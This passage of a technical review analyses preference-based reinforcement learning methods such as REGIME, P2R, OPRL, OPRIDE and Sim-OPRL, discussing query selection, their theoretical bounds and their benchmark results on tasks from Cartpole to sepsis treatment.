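| 3 | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.390 | (1, 0) |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.27 | 0.390 | (0, 0.8) |

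After the first choice, Σ has diagonal entries 2 and 1, which halves the squared norms of the two pairs that point in the first direction. If REGIME took the longest differences, it would choose (0.9, 0) second, which would mostly repeat the first question.

These calculations don't use the preference answers, so the same trajectories can be used to learn several rewards. For example, a hospital could have one group of clinicians judge the trajectories on recovery and another on side effects, as long as both rewards are weighted sums of the same features.

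REGIME's bound of κ²d²/ε² answers leaves out the number of steps, H, and the sizes of the features and weights. If the features and weights at each step have length at most 1, the bound in the full theorem is 4H⁵ times this figure, or 400,000 times for ten steps.

REGIME also depends on a reward-free oracle, which Zhan and colleagues assume is available. This procedure explores without a reward and returns a transition model that is accurate on average for every policy in the class. Such procedures exist for finite tables of states and actions and for some larger problems with low-dimensional structure. The model must be very accurate. When the features and weights have length at most 1, the permitted error in the predicted next-state probabilities is ε divided by 6√(H⁵·d·log N), or about ε/27,000 with ten steps, ten features and log N = 20. A variant for transitions that are linear in the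 features estimates each policy's average features directly, so it doesn't need a full transition model.

The action-level variant asks the annotator to compare single actions. For each step of the episode, it chooses two policies by the same information criterion and runs the first policy up to that step. Each policy then proposes an action for the state reached, and the annotator says which action is better, assuming ideal decisions afterwards. κ then depends only on the largest loss that a single wrong action can cause. If a ten-step treatment can earn ten points but one wrong action never loses more than one point, κ² falls from about 485 million to about 26. This reduction disappears if a single mistake can ruin the whole episode, as a fatal overdose would. The variant also assumes that the long-run loss from each action is a weighted sum of known features, which is harder to justify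 than the same assumption about immediate rewards.

### Random draws instead of a search over policies

PbOP and REGIME both search for a pair of policies, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) deterministic policies, even counting only those whose action depends on just the state and the step. Ordinary planning uses dynamic programming to avoid listing them all. It starts at the last step and works backwards, finding the best action in each state given the best later actions.

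This works because total reward is a sum over steps. REGIME's criterion is instead a norm of average features, so the best action in one state depends on what the policy does in states it reaches in other episodes. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that the search amounts to maximising a convex function, which is NP-hard in general. They cite Efroni and colleagues' result that the search is intractable even with finitely many states and actions and known transitions.

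*Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) replaces the search with random noise. Its main algorithm assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in known features. In each round, the algorithm fits the reward weights to the answers so far and adds Gaussian noise to them, with more noise in directions that past comparisons have covered poorly. It also adds noise to its estimates of future reward. It then uses dynamic programming to find the best policy, treating these noisy estimates as correct.

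Noise leads to exploration because it sometimes makes a poorly understood policy look excellent, which the system then tries. In the related analysis by Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, each draw has at least an 8.5% chance of being as optimistic as the most optimistic reward model in the confidence set. Such draws are frequent enough to keep the regret of order √T, though with a larger constant and a worse dependence on the number of features.

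The system compares a trajectory from the new policy with one from the previous round's policy. Wu and Sun contrast this with the common practice of drawing both trajectories from the same policy. As a policy becomes more deterministic, its trajectories become more alike, and comparing them provides less information.

Their algorithm repeatedly draws two reward models at random and calculates how much they disagree about the difference in reward between two trajectories. It sends the pair of trajectories to an annotator only if the average disagreement is above a threshold. With Gaussian noise, this average is exactly proportional to the norm that REGIME maximises. Calculating the average for one given pair is easy, whereas REGIME has to maximise the norm over all pairs of policies.

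The threshold determines how many answers the algorithm buys. If it is T^(−β) for T rounds, with β between 0 and 1/2, regret is of order T^(1−β) and the number of queries is of order T^(2β). For a million rounds, leaving out every factor except T, this gives:

| β | Order of regret | Order of the number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 31,600 | 1,000 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

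Sekhari and colleagues prove a lower bound showing that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off in its dependence on T. But the omitted factors are large. The bound on the number of queries also contains d⁴(κ + B²)², where B limits the size of the reward weights. With 10 features and a reward range of 1, this factor is more than 250,000, and the bound in the middle row would then exceed 250 million queries. The algorithm can ask at most one query per round, so the theorem gives no useful limit on the number of answers at this scale.

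For nonlinear models, Wu and Sun use Thompson sampling, drawing a reward model and a transition model from their posterior distributions. The guarantee then covers average regret over problems drawn from a known prior. Calculating the exact posteriors is the bottleneck, so Wu and Sun suggest approximating them by training several models on resampled data.

### Batches and experimental design

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues still assume a linear reward but not linear transitions. Instead, they assume that an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any given reward. Their basic method draws a noisy reward model in each round, trains a policy on it, and compares a trajectory from that policy with one from the previous policy. Its regret is at most of order √(κd³T), ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas Wu and Sun's bound grows with d³.

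A pure-exploration version centres the noise on zero, so it explores without regard to which policies look good so far. It returns a policy within ε of the best after on the order of κd³/ε² rounds. REGIME's bound of κ²d²/ε² is smaller if κ is below d and larger if κ is above d. With 10 features and a reward range of 5, the bounds are about 150,000/ε² answers for the pure-exploration version and 2.3 million/ε² for REGIME, leaving out constants, logarithms and the other factors in the theorems.

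The improved method asks its questions in batches. It collects pairs of trajectories without showing them to annotators until the determinant of the information matrix has grown by a fixed factor. Then it builds a list of questions from the batch, each time adding the pair that increases the determinant most. It stops when the determinant reaches the level that one question about every pair in the batch would have produced. A few well-chosen questions are often enough, and annotators can answer the whole list in parallel. If the determinant has to double each time, a million rounds with 10 features need at most about 170 batches, provided each trajectory's feature vector has length at most 1. In the worst case, the total number of answers still has to grow in proportion to T to keep regret of order √T.

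Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested these methods on Cartpole, a simulated task in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole balanced. A program generated the preferences from the task's own reward function. Each run had 30 rounds of five comparisons, so even the basic method used at most 150 comparisons. Over ten runs, all the variants performed about as well as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained with 4,915,200 evaluations of the true reward. The variant with experimental design reached the highest performance and needed significantly fewer comparisons than the others.

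The comparison with 4.9 million applies only to feedback. The preference methods ran 30 PPO steps in each of 30 rounds, or 900 in total, while the baseline apparently ran 50, so they probably used much more simulated experience. That is a good trade if simulated experience is easier to get than human annotation, but the extra experience would be much harder to collect on a physical robot. Cartpole is also an easy task, and the experiment used no human answers.

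### P2R: asking only when the reward is uncertain

Wang and colleagues propose another way to use ordinary reinforcement learning. Their Preference-to-Reward interface, P2R, sits between a standard algorithm and the annotators. It first records one trajectory τ₀ from a random policy. Whenever the algorithm needs the reward of a new trajectory τ, P2R checks whether all plausible reward functions give nearly the same difference in reward between τ and τ₀. If they do, it returns that difference without asking the annotators. Otherwise, it has annotators compare τ with τ₀ many times, converts the share of wins into a reward difference, and removes the reward functions that no longer fit.

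The standard algorithm uses as many environment samples as it would with a visible reward, as long as it tolerates small errors in that reward. The number of queries is of order d_R²κ²/g², where d_R is the Eluder dimension of the reward class and g is the reward error the algorithm tolerates. Wang and colleagues therefore say that the number of human queries does not scale with the number of environment samples. Making the environment harder to explore does not change the bound on queries if the reward and the tolerated error stay the same.

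The number of queries may still be large, and may even exceed the number of episodes. For a finite table of S states and A actions, with annotators comparing single actions by their immediate reward, the published bounds are of order H³SA/ε² episodes and H²S²A²κ²/ε² queries. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 10 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound on queries is about 26,000 times the bound on episodes. A table has a separate reward for every state and action, and P2R has to learn every reward that matters to the algorithm.

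The repeated comparisons also require many answers. For a reward class of dimension 10, a reward range of 1, an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%, the formula gives about 137,000 answers per pair, not counting an unspecified constant. These answers must be independent, but a clinician who sees the same two patients again will probably repeat the first answer. The fixed opponent is another problem, because policies beat the random trajectory almost every time as they improve. Wu and Sun's method reduces this problem by comparing each policy with a recent one.

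P2R requires a known function for turning reward differences into probabilities. Wang and colleagues prove that if there are even two possibilities for this function, the answers may not determine the best policy. The same is true if annotators always choose the better trajectory. Suppose one treatment always gives a medium result and another gives a good or a bad result with equal probability. Error-free answers would show only that good is better than medium and medium is better than bad. Which treatment has the higher average reward depends on the sizes of these two differences, which can be inferred from the answers only if annotators sometimes choose the worse result.

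### Learning the best policy or the whole reward

REGIME is designed to learn the reward weights in every direction that some policy can reach. In the example with three pairs, two of the first four questions concern the second feature. If all the good policies have the same amount of that feature, those questions do not help choose between them. PbOP avoids many such questions by dropping policies that can no longer be best.

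In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues maintain a probability distribution over reward functions and use it to find several policies that could plausibly be optimal. They then choose the query expected to reveal most about the difference in total reward between those policies. In their experiments, this gave similar or better policies with significantly fewer queries than methods that try to reduce the overall error of the reward model.

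In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) describe a related problem in deep reinforcement learning. Many methods chose queries to improve the reward model as a whole, so the queries often concerned behaviour that the current policy no longer produced. Answers to those queries could improve the reward model without improving the policy. Hu and colleagues instead drew queries mainly from recent behaviour and gave recent experience more weight in training, which made better use of the feedback in simulated control tasks.

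The results of the 2025 Cartpole experiment are less clear. The standard version of the method by Schlaginhaufen and colleagues runs policies that look good under a plausible reward model, while the pure-exploration version ignores the answers when it chooses what to run. As expected, the pure-exploration version behaved poorly during training. Yet its final policy was also about as good as PPO's with the true reward, again after at most 150 answers. On a task this simple, learning the whole reward took few enough answers that concentrating on the best policies was unnecessary. The case for concentrating on them is stronger when the reward has many features and most of them do not affect the choice between good policies.

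## Choosing which stored trajectories to compare

The hospital in the three-treatment example has records of patients who received A and of patients who received C. If a clinician is still available, she can compare one record of each kind and say which patient did better, without anyone receiving a new treatment. People can compare a robot's logged trajectories in the same way when further trials would be dangerous or expensive. Someone must still choose which pairs to compare, and 1,000 stored trajectories make 499,500 pairs.

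### OPRL step by step

*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021) proposed OPAL, a method for this setting. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) renamed it Offline Preference-based Reward Learning (OPRL).

1. Cut the stored trajectories into short segments and pair them at random to form a pool of possible queries.
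2. Collect answers to a few random queries and fit seven reward networks to them, each from a different random starting point.
3. For every pair in the pool, calculate how much the networks disagree about which segment is better.
4. Ask about the pair with the most disagreement, add the answer to the data and retrain the networks. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.
5. Use the learned reward to label every recorded transition.
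6. Run an ordinary offline reinforcement-learning algorithm on the labelled dataset.

Ensemble disagreement is p(1 − p), where p is the share of networks that predict the first of the two segments will be preferred. With seven networks, a four-to-three split gives 0.245, a six-to-one split gives 0.122 and a unanimous prediction gives 0.

This score doesn't account for how confident each network is, so Shin and colleagues also tested information gain, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Suppose four networks give the first segment a 99% chance of winning and three give it 1%. The expected gain from an answer is about 0.9 bits, out of a possible 1. If the predictions are 51% and 49% instead, the disagreement score is the same but the gain is about 0.0003 bits, because every network predicts nearly a coin toss and one answer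 cannot show which of them is right.

The last step can join pieces of different trajectories. In one test, the dataset contained only trips between random points in an open maze, and one of the researchers preferred segments that went counter-clockwise. No stored segment showed a complete orbit, yet the learned policy orbited the maze. In another test, Shin and colleagues started from 1,000 random trajectories in a modified Cartpole. The pole was upright and in view for an average of 23 of 200 steps in the stored trajectories and 111 under the learned policy.

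### Tasks that need no reward

Before they compared ways of choosing queries, Shin and colleagues checked whether the usual test problems need a reward at all. They took tasks from D4RL, a public collection of recorded control data, and replaced every reward with zero or with the dataset's average. These are some of their results with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), one of four offline algorithms they tried:

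| Task | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |
| Maze2D-Umaze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 |
| Hopper-Medium | 1152.1 | 1192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 |
| HalfCheetah-Expert | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 |

In the mazes, the policy is useless without the true reward. In the other two tasks, with simulated hopping and running robots, the reward makes little difference. Offline algorithms stay close to the recorded actions because they cannot test other actions, so they can perform well without the true reward if the recordings are good.

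When all rewards are zero, AWR is exactly plain imitation. It trains the policy to reproduce the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that turned out better than expected. With zero rewards, no action turns out better than any other, so all the weights are equal. A nonzero constant reward can carry some information. If an episode ends as soon as the robot falls, a positive constant favours recordings in which the robot stayed up longer.

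A high score on such a task therefore doesn't show that the reward model is good. Shin and colleagues based their main comparison on five tasks where the trivial rewards did clearly worse: the two mazes, a traffic-merging problem, HalfCheetah with random recordings, and a robot kitchen.

### Random selection against disagreement in OPRL's tests

A program answered the queries according to the true reward. The scores below are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the policy trained on the true reward gets 100. The interquartile mean weights the middle of the three runs four times as heavily as each of the others.

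| Task | Random, mean | Disagreement, mean | Random, interquartile mean | Disagreement, interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Umaze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.5 | 96.2 |
| Maze2D-Medium | 71.6 | 86.4 | 90.6 | 91.4 |
| HalfCheetah-Random | 96.1 | 113.7 | 99.3 | 101.6 |
| Kitchen-Complete | 79.6 | 105.0 | 75.2 | 138.5 |
| Flow-Merge | 110.1 | 89.0 | – | – |

The budgets were about 10 and 15 answers in the mazes and 200 for HalfCheetah. Disagreement has a higher mean than random selection in 14 of the 16 tasks that Shin and colleagues report. They write that it beat random selection on all five main tasks, but random selection is ahead on Flow-Merge in their table. The advantage also depends heavily on individual runs. In the medium maze, it falls from 15 points to less than one when the best and worst runs are given less weight.

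The best way to choose queries also depends on the offline algorithm. When Shin and colleagues replaced AWR with conservative Q-learning, random queries scored higher in both mazes, by 87.0 to 54.8 and 41.1 to 33.1. They suggest that query selection can interact with policy training in complex ways.

Six volunteers also answered 100 queries each about the medium maze, and the researchers trained policies on 15 of each person's answers. Policies averaged 119.8 when the answers were chosen at random and 117.3 when they were chosen by disagreement, compared with 134.6 for policies trained on the true reward (these scores are not normalised). With all 600 answers in one pool, the two selection methods performed equally well. Shin and colleagues think 100 candidates are too few for active selection to help much, which is plausible because the simulated tests drew on far larger pools.

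Flow-Merge may be an example of the problem Hu and colleagues described, in which answers improve the reward model but not the policy. After ten rounds, the networks trained on disagreement queries predicted 88% of held-out comparisons correctly, against 84% for random queries, but led to a worse policy.

### OPRIDE: disagreement about value

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) motivate *OPRIDE* with a four-action example of this weakness. Two of the actions end the episode with an immediate reward that could be anything between −1 and 1. The other two give an immediate reward of exactly zero but lead to states with high later rewards. A method that selects comparisons by reward uncertainty will have people compare the first two actions, although the best policy never takes either.

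OPRIDE uses uncertainty in value functions instead, because uncertainty about rewards that only poor actions lead to has little effect on estimates of future reward under good behaviour. It repeats four steps for each query.

1. Fit two reward networks to the answers so far.
2. Train a value function for each of them on the stored data, using implicit Q-learning, a standard offline algorithm.
3. Find the stored pair of segments τ₁ and τ₂ with the largest value of |(V₁(τ₁) − V₂(τ₁)) − (V₁(τ₂) − V₂(τ₂))|, where V₁ and V₂ are the two value functions.
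4. Ask which segment is better and add the answer to the data.

If V₁ gives the two segments values of 8 and 4 and V₂ gives them 3 and 6, the criterion is |5 − (−2)| = 7. V₁ puts the first segment ahead by 4 and V₂ puts the second ahead by 3, so the answer will be strong evidence against one of the functions. If the values are 8 and 9 under V₁ and 3 and 4 under V₂, the criterion is zero. The functions differ by 5 on each segment, but both put the second ahead by 1, so comparing the segments cannot distinguish the functions.

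One drawback is that the criterion is also 7 if the first segment is ahead by 9 under V₁ and by 2 under V₂. If we treat these values as rewards in the Bradley-Terry model, the first segment's predicted win rates are 99.99% and 88%, so it will probably win whichever function is right. OPRL's disagreement score would be zero for this pair.

After the last query, OPRIDE labels the dataset with the average of the reward networks' predictions and trains the final policy. To keep the policy from pursuing overestimated rewards, it lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7 for the 30% of state-action pairs in each training batch whose estimated values vary most across the ensemble. The discount factor multiplies a reward's weight once for every step the reward lies in the future, so for these pairs a reward ten steps ahead keeps 3% of its weight instead of 90%.

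### What ten answers achieved

Yang and colleagues tested OPRIDE on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and on AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot must navigate a maze. They compared it with OPRL and with Information Directed Reward Learning, Lindner and colleagues' method, which targets differences between plausible optimal policies. Each method was limited to ten answers, again from a program. On ten Meta-World tasks, OPRIDE averaged 65.3, Information Directed Reward Learning 57.0 and OPRL 30.4. On AntMaze, the averages were 56.8, 52.8 and 27.1, in the same order.

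The individual OPRIDE scores on Meta-World average 67.3, so the printed figure seems to be a slip. Across all 24 Meta-World tasks in the appendix, the averages are 61.3, 52.5 and 32.9, so the advantage does not come from the choice of ten tasks. The comparison with OPRL is less secure, because Yang and colleagues describe its budget as one initial query and three rounds of one query each, "making a total of 10", but that adds up to four.

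Yang and colleagues ran a control to find out how much of these scores came from the answers. Li and colleagues had reported in 2024 that offline algorithms can do well even with wrong rewards, an effect they call survival instinct. Yang's group therefore trained the same offline algorithm with zero rewards, with random rewards between 0 and 1, and with the true rewards reversed in sign. The table adds OPRL's scores on the same tasks.

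| Task | Zero | Random numbers | Reversed | OPRL | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee-push | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 59.4 |
| Disassemble | 9.3 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 8.4 | 26.6 |
| Hammer | 38.1 | 46.1 | 22.6 | 16.4 | 50.3 |
| Push | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 59.1 |
| Push-wall | 81.9 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 7.4 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 34.3 | 45.4 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 6.8 | 78.5 |
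| Mean | 36.7 | 36.2 | 17.8 | 12.2 | 60.2 |

OPRIDE scored about 24 points higher than zero rewards. Most of that gain comes from coffee-push and sweep, while on push and soccer the best wrong reward did almost as well as OPRIDE. OPRL did worse than zero rewards on six of the seven tasks, and its mean was below even that of the reversed reward. A reward model fitted to a few badly chosen comparisons can evidently be worse than none, because it pulls the policy away from recordings worth imitating. Much of OPRIDE's lead over OPRL therefore reflects how badly OPRL did, so zero rewards are the fairer baseline.

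Yang and colleagues point out that the control was harder to pass with their data than with Li and colleagues' data. Only 5% of Yang and colleagues' recordings came from a noisy version of a competent scripted policy, and the rest came from a variant that acted at random 80% of the time. Li and colleagues' recordings all came from the noisy scripted policy.

Yang and colleagues also recruited 15 people with gaming experience to answer 50 queries per game about recordings of five Atari games. OPRIDE scored highest in all five. In Breakout, it scored 257, compared with 154 for Information Directed Reward Learning and 126 for OPRL.

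### Does disagreement beat random selection?

In an ablation on seven Meta-World tasks, Yang and colleagues changed one part of OPRIDE at a time. With the lower discount factor and random queries, the average score was 58.1. With disagreement queries it was 56.8, and with OPRIDE's own criterion 83.5. Disagreement was ahead of random selection on three tasks and behind on four. (Another of their tables makes the lower discount factor look much better than a penalty on uncertain rewards, by 83.5 to 46.6. But the penalty scores match those of the runs with random queries, so the choice of queries probably accounts for most of that gap.)

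This seems to contradict Pace and colleagues, who found that uncertainty sampling from stored trajectories reached the same quality with 34% to 42% fewer answers than random sampling on three tasks, and with 6% fewer on a very simple one. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict:

| | Shin and colleagues | Pace and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
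| Tasks | Mazes, locomotion, traffic, kitchen | Small grids, HalfCheetah, sepsis | Robot arm |
| Answers | About 10 to 200 | 30 to several hundred | 10 |
| Reward networks | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| What counts as disagreement | Split over which segment wins | Largest gap in predicted win probability | Largest gap in predicted reward difference |
| Measure | Score at a fixed budget | Answers needed to come within 20 points of the best policy | Score at a fixed budget |

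The small budget is probably the main reason. An ensemble can identify informative pairs only if its networks disagree about what the answers haven't yet settled. After two or three answers, their disagreement mostly reflects their random starting points. Shin and colleagues found a sign of this with HalfCheetah, where disagreement helped less after 25 initial random queries than after 50. It also helped less after 100, which they suggest is because random queries alone had already produced a good reward model. Using only two networks makes the estimate of disagreement noisier still.

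The maze results only partly fit this explanation, because disagreement did well there with 10 or 15 answers. But a maze state is only four numbers, so a few answers are more informative there. The quality of the recordings may also matter. When most of the stored behaviour is close to random, the pair with the most uncertain reward will often show two kinds of failure. OPRIDE's criterion is designed to avoid such pairs, and its gains were largest on peg insertion and sweeping, where both alternatives scored below 30.

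If a project can collect only ten answers, the evidence favours choosing trajectories by a criterion based on values. Choosing them by simple disagreement is not reliably better than choosing at random. If the project can collect a hundred or more answers, using disagreement is likely to reduce the number it needs.

### What the theorems cover

In the bound that Pace and colleagues proved for OPRL's way of choosing pairs, the suboptimality gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

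ε_T + 2·α·κ·C_R·√( c·log(𝒩/δ) / N ).

Here ε_T is the transition term, N is the number of answers, and κ and 𝒩 are as before. C_R again measures coverage, but it is defined differently than in FREEHAND, as the average uncertainty about comparisons between the best policy's trajectories and reference trajectories, divided by the average uncertainty about random pairs of stored trajectories. If the stored trajectories include nothing like the best policy's, C_R is large, and choosing among them more cleverly cannot supply the missing behaviour.

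The factor α is the average uncertainty about random stored pairs divided by the average uncertainty about the pairs that people compared. Random sampling has α = 1. Uncertainty sampling prefers uncertain pairs, so Pace and colleagues conclude that α is at most 1. The number of answers needed grows with α², so α = 1/2 would cut it to a quarter. But the theorem doesn't give a value for α, and it allows α = 1, which would not reduce the number of answers. If the bound were tight, the reductions in their experiments would correspond to an α of about 0.76 to 0.81 on three tasks and 0.97 on the simplest.

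Even α ≤ 1 is not certain. The proof measures uncertainty with the final confidence set, but each pair was the most uncertain one only when it was selected. Its answer then reduces the uncertainty about that pair, possibly to below the average. The proof also relies on a lemma for independent samples from a fixed distribution, and a method that uses earlier answers to choose the next pair does not produce such samples. In addition, the theorem assumes a learned transition model and pessimistic planning, and the program that Shin and colleagues tested includes neither.

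The main theorem for OPRIDE bounds the expected gap, up to a constant, by

√( C†·log(N_D·|Q|·|Π|) / (N_D·(1 − γ)²) ) + √( κ·d·log(K·|ΔR|) / (K·(1 − γ)) ).

N_D is the size of the stored dataset, K the number of answers, C† a coverage coefficient and γ the discount factor. |Q|, |Π| and |ΔR| are the numbers of candidate value functions, policies and reward-difference functions, and d is the Eluder dimension of the reward-difference class. The κ inside the root looks too optimistic, because the proof's step from errors in probability to errors in reward should give κ², as in the bounds for REGIME and FREEHAND.

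This theorem describes a different procedure from the one in the experiments. The analysed version, which resembles PbOP, picks the two candidate policies whose relative value is most uncertain and samples a new trajectory from each. That requires running the policies, which a closed environment does not allow. The experimental version picks two stored segments, replaces the confidence sets with two networks, and adds the lower discount factor, which is not part of the analysis.

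Yang and colleagues state a second theorem for stored trajectories. It adds a term of order √( C·log(N_D·|ΔR|) / (N_D·(1 − γ)) ), where C is the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and how often the stored trajectories do. They omit the proof of this term, calling it standard. The term does not depend on K, so collecting more answers does not reduce it; only a larger store, or one that better covers the states a good policy visits, can.

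## Comparing trajectories simulated in a learned model

In the two-drug records, every patient received drug 1 on one of the last two days and drug 2 on the other, so comparing stored trajectories could never show which drug was better. But the records are enough to build a simulator, because the patient's state never changes. We can simulate one patient who receives drug 1 on both days and another who receives drug 2 on both days, then ask a clinician which course is better. The total rewards are 2 and 0, so under the Bradley-Terry model the clinician would choose the better drug 88% of the time. The majority of three independent answers would be correct 96% of the time.

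Sim-OPRL, the method of Pace and colleagues, generates comparisons of this kind without any new interaction with the environment.

### Sim-OPRL step by step

1. Fit a transition model to the recorded state changes by maximum likelihood, and build a confidence set around it.
2. Fit a reward function to the answers so far, and build a confidence set around that as well.
3. For each reward function in the set, find the best policy under a pessimistic transition model. These policies form the candidate policy set.
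4. Choose the two candidates whose trajectories have the most uncertain preference on average, measuring this uncertainty as PbOP does.
5. Simulate one trajectory from each of these policies, ask which is better and add the answer to the data. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the budget runs out.
6. Return the policy with the best worst-case reward over both confidence sets.

In the two-drug case, some plausible reward functions favour drug 1 and others favour drug 2. Step 3 therefore produces a policy that always gives drug 1 and one that always gives drug 2, and step 4 compares them.

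The implementation replaces each confidence set with five models, each trained on a different random resample of the data. It trains one policy for each reward model, subtracting a penalty from the reward wherever the transition models disagree. It then simulates each policy ten times and requests a preference between the two trajectories, from different policies, on which the reward models disagree most. It trains the final policy with penalties for both kinds of disagreement, and the user has to set their sizes.

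### Why it treats rewards and transitions differently

Sim-OPRL is optimistic about rewards. It collects a clinician's feedback on any policy that would be best under some plausible reward function, and if the policy is poor, the feedback helps to rule it out. It is pessimistic about transitions because the feedback can't correct a mistake about how patients respond to a drug.

Suppose the simulator predicts a reward of 60 for a common treatment, with an uncertainty of 5 due to the transition model. For a treatment that few patients received, it predicts 70 with an uncertainty of 40. Pace and colleagues' version of PbOP adds the uncertainty to the reward. The rare treatment then scores 110 against 65, so PbOP tries it in the live environment, which shows how well it works. Sim-OPRL subtracts the uncertainty, so it selects the common treatment, which scores 55 against 30. Simulating the rare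 treatment would only reproduce the uncertain prediction, and a query about it could waste an answer on an outcome that would never happen to a real patient.

### The bound

With probability at least 1 − δ, the suboptimality gap is at most

H·R_max·C_T·√( c_T·log(H·𝒩_T/δ) / N_o ) + 2κ·√( c_R·log(𝒩_R/δ) / N_p ).

The first term is the transition term ε_T, and the second is the reward term. N_o is the number of recorded transitions, N_p the number of answers and R_max the largest possible reward of a trajectory. 𝒩_T and 𝒩_R measure the richness of the transition and reward classes, and C_T measures how well the recorded transitions cover the best policy's states and actions. H, κ and the constants are defined as before.

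The bound for OPRL has the same transition term, but its reward term also contains the coverage factor C_R. Sim-OPRL avoids this factor because its comparisons need not resemble stored trajectories. As long as the true reward function is in the confidence set, the candidate policies include the one that would be best under the pessimistic transition model if the rewards were known. Sim-OPRL queries the candidates on which the reward functions in this set disagree most, which also limits their disagreement about that policy.

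C_T remains because the simulator's only information about transitions comes from the records. But C_T is at most the per-step coverage ratio, which is often far smaller than the trajectory-level ratio.

The reward term is probably too small, because the proof takes the largest disagreement about each compared pair and bounds its average by the average error of a single reward function. Suppose there are ten pairs and ten plausible reward functions, each wrong by 1 on a different pair and right on the other nine. Every function has a mean squared error of 0.1, yet the largest squared error on each pair is 1. For linear rewards with d features, correcting this step would multiply the number of answers needed by up to d, raising the order from the κ²d/ε² that Pace and colleagues state to as much as κ²d²/ε², the same as REGIME's. The proof also treats the queries as independent samples, as OPRL's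 bound does. The analysis of the original PbOP does not need this assumption and also has no reward-coverage factor, so the absence of that factor here is probably sound.

### How transition error affects the query budget

For a target gap ε of 20, the growth of the number of answers like 1/(ε − ε_T)² gives:

| Transition error ε_T | Gap left for reward error | Answers needed, relative to a perfect simulator |
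|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1 |
| 5 | 15 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 15 | 5 | 16 |
| 18 | 2 | 100 |

Raising the transition error from 5 to 15 multiplies the number of answers by nine. The bound on transition error shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so reducing it from 15 to 10 takes 2.25 times as many records and saves three quarters of the answers. Reducing it from 10 to 5 then requires quadrupling the records and saves just over half of the remaining answers. More records are therefore most valuable when the simulator is only just good enough. A hospital cannot tell where it falls in this table, because measuring ε_T requires the true reward function and trials on real patients.

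The final gap can be smaller than ε_T, even though the bound adds the two errors. Pace and colleagues show this with a single decision between two actions, which we can treat as two treatments. Recovery earns a reward of 1 and any other outcome earns 0.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of recovery | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Estimated chance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Uncertainty about the chance | 0.4 | 0.1 |
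| Worst-case reward if the rewards are known | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Worst-case reward if they are not | 0 | 0 |

A pessimistic planner given the true rewards picks treatment 2 and loses 0.4, so ε_T is 0.4. If the planner instead has only a rough estimate of 0.5 for the reward of either outcome, with an uncertainty of 0.5, both treatments have a worst-case value of zero. The planner may then break the tie in favour of treatment 1, which is the best choice, and the gap is zero. More answers could do harm here, because once they show that recovery is better, the planner switches to treatment 2.

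### Queries needed in the experiments

Pace and colleagues counted how many answers each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 0-to-100 scale. The table gives the mean and 95% confidence interval over six runs. The OPRL column is for uncertainty sampling.

| Task | OPRL | Sim-OPRL | PbOP (live environment) | Saving of Sim-OPRL over OPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP | 30 ± 4 | 4 ± 2 | 4 ± 2 | 87% |
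| Gridworld | 66 ± 7 | 49 ± 7 | 32 ± 4 | 26% |
| FourRooms | 53 ± 5 | 41 ± 5 | 25 ± 3 | 23% |
| HalfCheetah | 71 ± 8 | 50 ± 10 | 36 ± 3 | 30% |
| Sepsis | 642 ± 72 | 225 ± 46 | 75 ± 11 | 65% |

The first three tasks are a problem with five states, a four-by-four grid, and a maze of four rooms. HalfCheetah uses a million recorded transitions from a simulated running robot taking random actions.

The star problem shows the advantage of simulation most clearly. Every stored trajectory passes through the same state with a negative reward, so that reward mostly cancels out when people compare them. Sim-OPRL can instead compare a route that avoids the state with one that passes through it. On the three middle tasks the saving is about a quarter, and part of it may come from how Pace and colleagues ran OPRL. To save computing time, they had OPRL choose each query from only 45 pairs, while Sim-OPRL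 had ten trajectories from each of five policies, which make up to 1,000 pairs across policies.

The sepsis task has 1,440 patient states and three on-or-off treatments (antibiotics, ventilation and drugs that raise blood pressure). The reward is +1 if the patient survives and −1 if the patient dies. The simulator is learned from a large set of good records, 10,000 episodes of 20 steps from a policy that is optimal apart from 10% noise. Real records from less skilled doctors would probably give a worse simulator and require more answers.

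PbOP's lower counts require many episodes in the live environment, which the table does not include. The original candidate policy set is infeasible to compute, so the practical version keeps one policy for each reward model, as Sim-OPRL does, but runs each policy ten times in the live environment. With five policies, that is 50 real episodes each time it looks for new pairs, compared with two in the original. The sepsis figure for PbOP is approximate at best, because the reported average is 75 but Pace and colleagues collected answers in batches of 100 on that task.

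### Which parts of the method matter

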